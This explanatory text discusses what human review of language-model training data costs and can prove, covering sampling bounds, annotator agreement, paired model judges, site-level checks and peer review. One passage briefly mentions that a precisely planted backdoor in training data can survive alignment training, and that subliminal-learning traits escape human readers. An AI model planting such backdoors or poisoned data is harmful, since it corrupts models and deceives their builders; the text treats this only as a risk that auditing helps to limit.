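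A large AI company could afford to pay people to grade the pages that train its filter. Developers use models for this partly because they are faster. Reading the pages would take 100 people about six weeks, or 23,000 hours in total.

Specialist texts cost far more to check. A 6,000-word physics paper takes 25 minutes just to read, so three expert opinions on each of 100,000 papers would cost about $11 million. Checking the papers would still take less work than writing them. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) examines 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and argues that paying the people who produced the training text should be the largest cost of making a model.

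### What a random sample can prove

Suppose people read n randomly chosen documents and find no fault in any of them. If the true share of faulty documents is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^n

If the builder checks a large random sample of n texts and finds no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. At a fault rate of 3/n, the chance of finding no faults is about e^−3, or 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. If the sample contains one fault, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

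If people find no faults in a random sample of 1,000 documents, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 0.3%. To show that a fault affects fewer than one document in a million, they would have to read about three million documents without finding it. With one reader per document, that would take 50,000 hours and cost $1.55 million at the general rate.

Even a low rate of faulty documents can leave many of them in a large dataset. The finished DataComp-LM dataset has 3.2 billion documents, so a limit of 0.3% allows up to 9.6 million faulty ones, and a limit of one in a million allows up to 3,200. A small number of harmful documents can matter. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* notes that a precisely planted backdoor can do damage that persists after alignment training.

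The calculation also assumes that readers notice every fault. If they notice only a share s of the faults, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). For example, if readers catch one false claim in three and find none in 1,000 documents, the limit on the rate of false documents is 0.9% instead of 0.3%. If s is zero, as it seems to be for the hidden traits in subliminal learning, reading any number of documents sets no limit on the rate.

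A builder has to draw the sample from the finished training set, because a limit on the fault rate established before filtering may not hold afterwards. If training repeats some documents, their chance of being sampled should rise in proportion.

Testing a filter is also difficult because a random sample may contain very few good pages. In the half of the Arabic test that used Common Crawl's ready-made text, only three of the 50 pages were good. Two of the filters classified 94% and 92% of the pages correctly but found none of the good ones. A filter that rejected every page would also have scored 94%.

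Ali and colleagues avoided this by choosing test pages according to the grades Llama had given them for FineWeb-Edu. They took 100 pages at each level from 0 to 4 and the 11 available at level 5. A sample like this is better for testing whether a filter recognizes good pages, but it overrepresents them, so it can't directly show how common they are in the crawl.

### How often readers agree

People often disagree about whether a document is good. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors, all unpaid volunteers, to label 499 random documents from their cleaned crawl as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labelled each document. Two readers of the same document agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents (56%).

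Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier to compare two detectors, corrects for this, and Fleiss's kappa does the same for larger groups. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%, so the kappa for these readers can't be higher than

(0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42

Kappa would be lower if one label were more common. If 70% of the labels were "good", for example, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be 0.31.

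Training annotators seems to help. Ali and colleagues had 15 annotators grade 511 pages using the FineWeb-Edu criteria, with three annotators per page. In a pilot without training, some annotators partly misunderstood the task even though they had written guidelines. After a training session, at least two of the three annotators gave the same grade on 78.5% of pages, and all three grades were within two points of each other on 86%. If annotators had picked from the six grades at random, these figures would have been about 44% and 39%.

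The researchers call this a high level of agreement, but two points is a wide margin when a filter has a single cut-off. Grades of 2, 3 and 4 would count as close, but at FineWeb-Edu's threshold the reader who gave a 2 would discard the page and the other two would keep it. On the remaining 14% of pages, the grades differed by at least three points.

Experts can disagree just as much before they settle on common rules. In *SciEval* (2026), two science-education researchers rated school science materials and agreed on 60.6% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.227. After they discussed and refined the rules, they agreed on 89.7%, with a kappa of 0.724.

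That improvement doesn't prove the later ratings were more accurate, because two people can learn to apply a bad rule consistently. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement between raters. It proposes judging labels by whether using them improves students' learning.

Some disagreement also comes from forcing annotators to choose one label when a document fits two. A page can be both a tutorial and a list of frequently asked questions. For this reason, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, allowed annotators to give up to two labels per category. The researchers adapted kappa to count overlapping answers.

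Human checkers have more room to disagree about specialist work, and fewer people can settle their disagreements. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found only modest agreement between human annotators on some criteria and concluded that those judgements were partly subjective.

Peer reviewers also have difficulty agreeing. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, which made different decisions on 23% of them. The conference accepts about a quarter of papers or slightly fewer, so random decisions at that rate would have differed on about 35%. This gives a kappa of only about 0.34, even though the reviewers were researchers in the field.

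### Whether human judgement predicts useful data

Li and colleagues collected labels to find out whether people can recognize text that improves models. They encouraged annotators to look at the benchmark tasks first. They then told them to consider whether a document would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained harmful material such as personal information or vulgar language.

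The annotators also saw examples of bad and good texts. The bad ones included a schedule for a telephone prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock. The good ones were a recipe for five-spice noodles and an article on the advantages of buying a travel book. That article is rather empty, with sentences like "They Provide Enormous Information", so the annotators may have learned from the examples to accept fluent filler.

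The researchers then measured how well several automatic filters agreed with the majority labels. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50%. They compared each filter's ROC-AUC with the benchmark scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on the documents that filter ranked in roughly the top 15%.

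Filters that agreed more closely with human annotators did not produce better models. A filter that prompts a language model to judge whether a document is useful had the highest agreement, at about 82%, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on the core tasks. Several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31. The fastText classifiers that led to the best and worst scores both had about 73% agreement with the annotators, so the human labels couldn't be used to predict which would produce the better model.

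Most individual tasks also showed no relationship between agreement with people and test scores. Greater agreement was weakly associated with somewhat better scores on StrategyQA, a question-answering test, and somewhat worse scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. There was still no clear relationship when only the 281 documents on which all three annotators agreed were used, so disagreement between annotators is probably not the main reason for the lack of one.

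Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and suggest that people might choose collections with too little variety. This is plausible because annotators see one document at a time, so the hundredth noodle recipe looks as good to them as the first, even if a model learns almost nothing more from it.

But the study tested only whether filters that agree with people produce better models. It didn't train a model on documents that people had chosen, and 499 documents would be far too few for that. Also, ROC-AUC measures agreement across all 499 documents, while a filter keeps only the top 15%, and two filters with the same ROC-AUC could differ considerably there.

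The benchmarks also partly explain the result, because leaving out private details earns no points on them and leaving out false claims earns few. The study is therefore decent evidence that people are poor at predicting benchmark scores from single documents, but not that they are poor judges of truth or harm.

A better test would be to have people label about 100,000 documents, train a classifier on those labels, and compare models trained on the text it selects with models trained on text selected by other filters. By the estimate above, the labels would cost about $155,000.

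### Choosing a judge with a few hundred grades

Ali and colleagues used a small amount of human grading to choose model graders rather than to train a filter. They machine-translated the 511 graded pages into 35 languages and tested which language models' rankings best matched those of the human annotators. They had the three best models, from Google, Mistral and Meta, grade more than 14 million documents, then trained small classifiers on those grades.

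On average, the small classifiers matched the human ranking slightly better than the large models used to train them, partly because they gave continuous scores instead of whole grades. In training experiments with 2-billion-parameter models, text selected by the classifiers produced better results than text selected by FineWeb2's rule-based filters. So human grades can contribute to a useful filter. This doesn't contradict the DataComp-LM result, because the experiments compared the classifiers with rules, not with a filter built without human grades.

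This approach took about 1,500 human grades, or roughly 26 hours at a minute each. The set now contains about 17,500 documents in 35 languages, but they are translations of the same English pages. They can test whether a model grades an English page consistently after translation, but not how well it grades a page originally written in Maltese, with its own subjects and conventions.

### Auditing where judges disagree

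Another way to reduce human reading is to have two models judge every document and ask people to read only those on which the models disagree. Suppose each model misjudges 100 of 1,000 documents. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same 10 documents, and they will disagree on 180. If people read those 180 and always decide correctly, 10 errors will remain, compared with 100 from one model alone.

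If the judges each make 100 errors and share 60 of them, they disagree on only 80 pages. People then have fewer pages to check, but the audit misses the 60 shared errors. Similar judges therefore make an audit look more successful than it is, because they disagree less often and more of their mistakes go undetected.

Judges are likely to share errors when they learn from similar text or from each other's grades. The students graded pages 0.77 points lower than Llama on average. If they had been shown only pages on which Llama and a second model disagreed, and the second model had scored pages as high as Llama did, they would never have seen many of the overrated pages. A builder should therefore also have people check a random sample of the pages on which the judges agree. In the example with 60 shared errors, 100 such pages would contain six or seven mistakes on average, enough to reveal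 the problem.

Classifiers can also disagree on too many documents for people to read. In one crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers disagreed on about 10.2 million of the 11.4 million documents that at least one of them picked as high quality. Checking each disputed document once would take 85 person-years of work and cost about $5.3 million. For most crawls, a builder would have to read a sample of the disagreements and use the results to adjust the filter.

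### Checking sources instead of pages

People can also decide which websites to trust, so that one decision covers many pages. This works best when a few sites supply most of the text. In OpenWebText, the replica of the pages that Reddit users upvoted, 1% of the 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents. Reading 30 pages from each of those 3,110 domains would take about 1,600 hours and cost $48,000 at the general rate.

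However, finding no faults in 30 pages only indicates that a site's fault rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 clean pages per site and cost about $480,000. That may be worthwhile for a reference site with thousands of articles, but not for a blog with six posts.

The remaining 308,000 domains have about six documents each, so a builder can check only some of them. Pages from one site tend to share the same faults, and reading several of them provides less information than reading the same number of unrelated pages. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent pages:

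n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of pages read, m is the number read from each site, and ρ is the correlation between faults on pages from the same site. Reading six pages from each of 1,000 random sites gives 6,000 pages. If ρ is 0.5, those pages provide only about as much information as 1,700 pages drawn at random from the same group.

Approving a whole site also works poorly for platforms that host many writers. A blogging service may contain both careful essays and spam, so the builder has to judge each author separately. A local newspaper's domain can later pass to someone who fills it with machine-written articles, and the old approval would admit those articles.

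### Reusing the work of editors and reviewers

Builders can avoid paying for some checks by using those that editors, librarians and peer reviewers have already made. But these people were often checking for different things. A catalogue record shows that a book exists and when it was published, but not whether its claims are true. Editors who know a lot about prose may know little about the science in the texts they edit.

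Peer reviewers come closest to the expert readers a builder would want to hire, and journals usually don't pay them. But reviewers rarely repeat an experiment or examine all the raw data. About half of the published social and behavioural findings in the replication projects described earlier failed to replicate.

Researchers also spend far less time on peer review than checking the web would take. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated that researchers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. If they spent that much time each year reading web pages instead, at one minute per page, they would need about 33 years to finish the DataComp-LM pool.

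Reviewers already struggle to keep up with conference submissions. NeurIPS received about 9,500 in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. The organizers can recruit more reviewers, but a field that grows this quickly has a larger share of newcomers, who have less experience judging papers.

Some reviewers now let language models write their reviews. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received about 19,500 submissions for its 2026 meeting. Pangram, the detector company, classified about 21% of the reviews as fully machine-written. As with web pages, that figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and a few reviewers may have used a model only to rewrite their own notes.

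The danger for a builder is that the label "peer-reviewed", which implies human judgment, comes to partly reflect a model's judgment. A filter trained on recently accepted papers could then learn a model's preferences even if people wrote every paper. A builder who doesn't want to exclude newer papers by date could pay experts to review a sample of them without seeing the original reviews, and to compare their decisions with the conference's.
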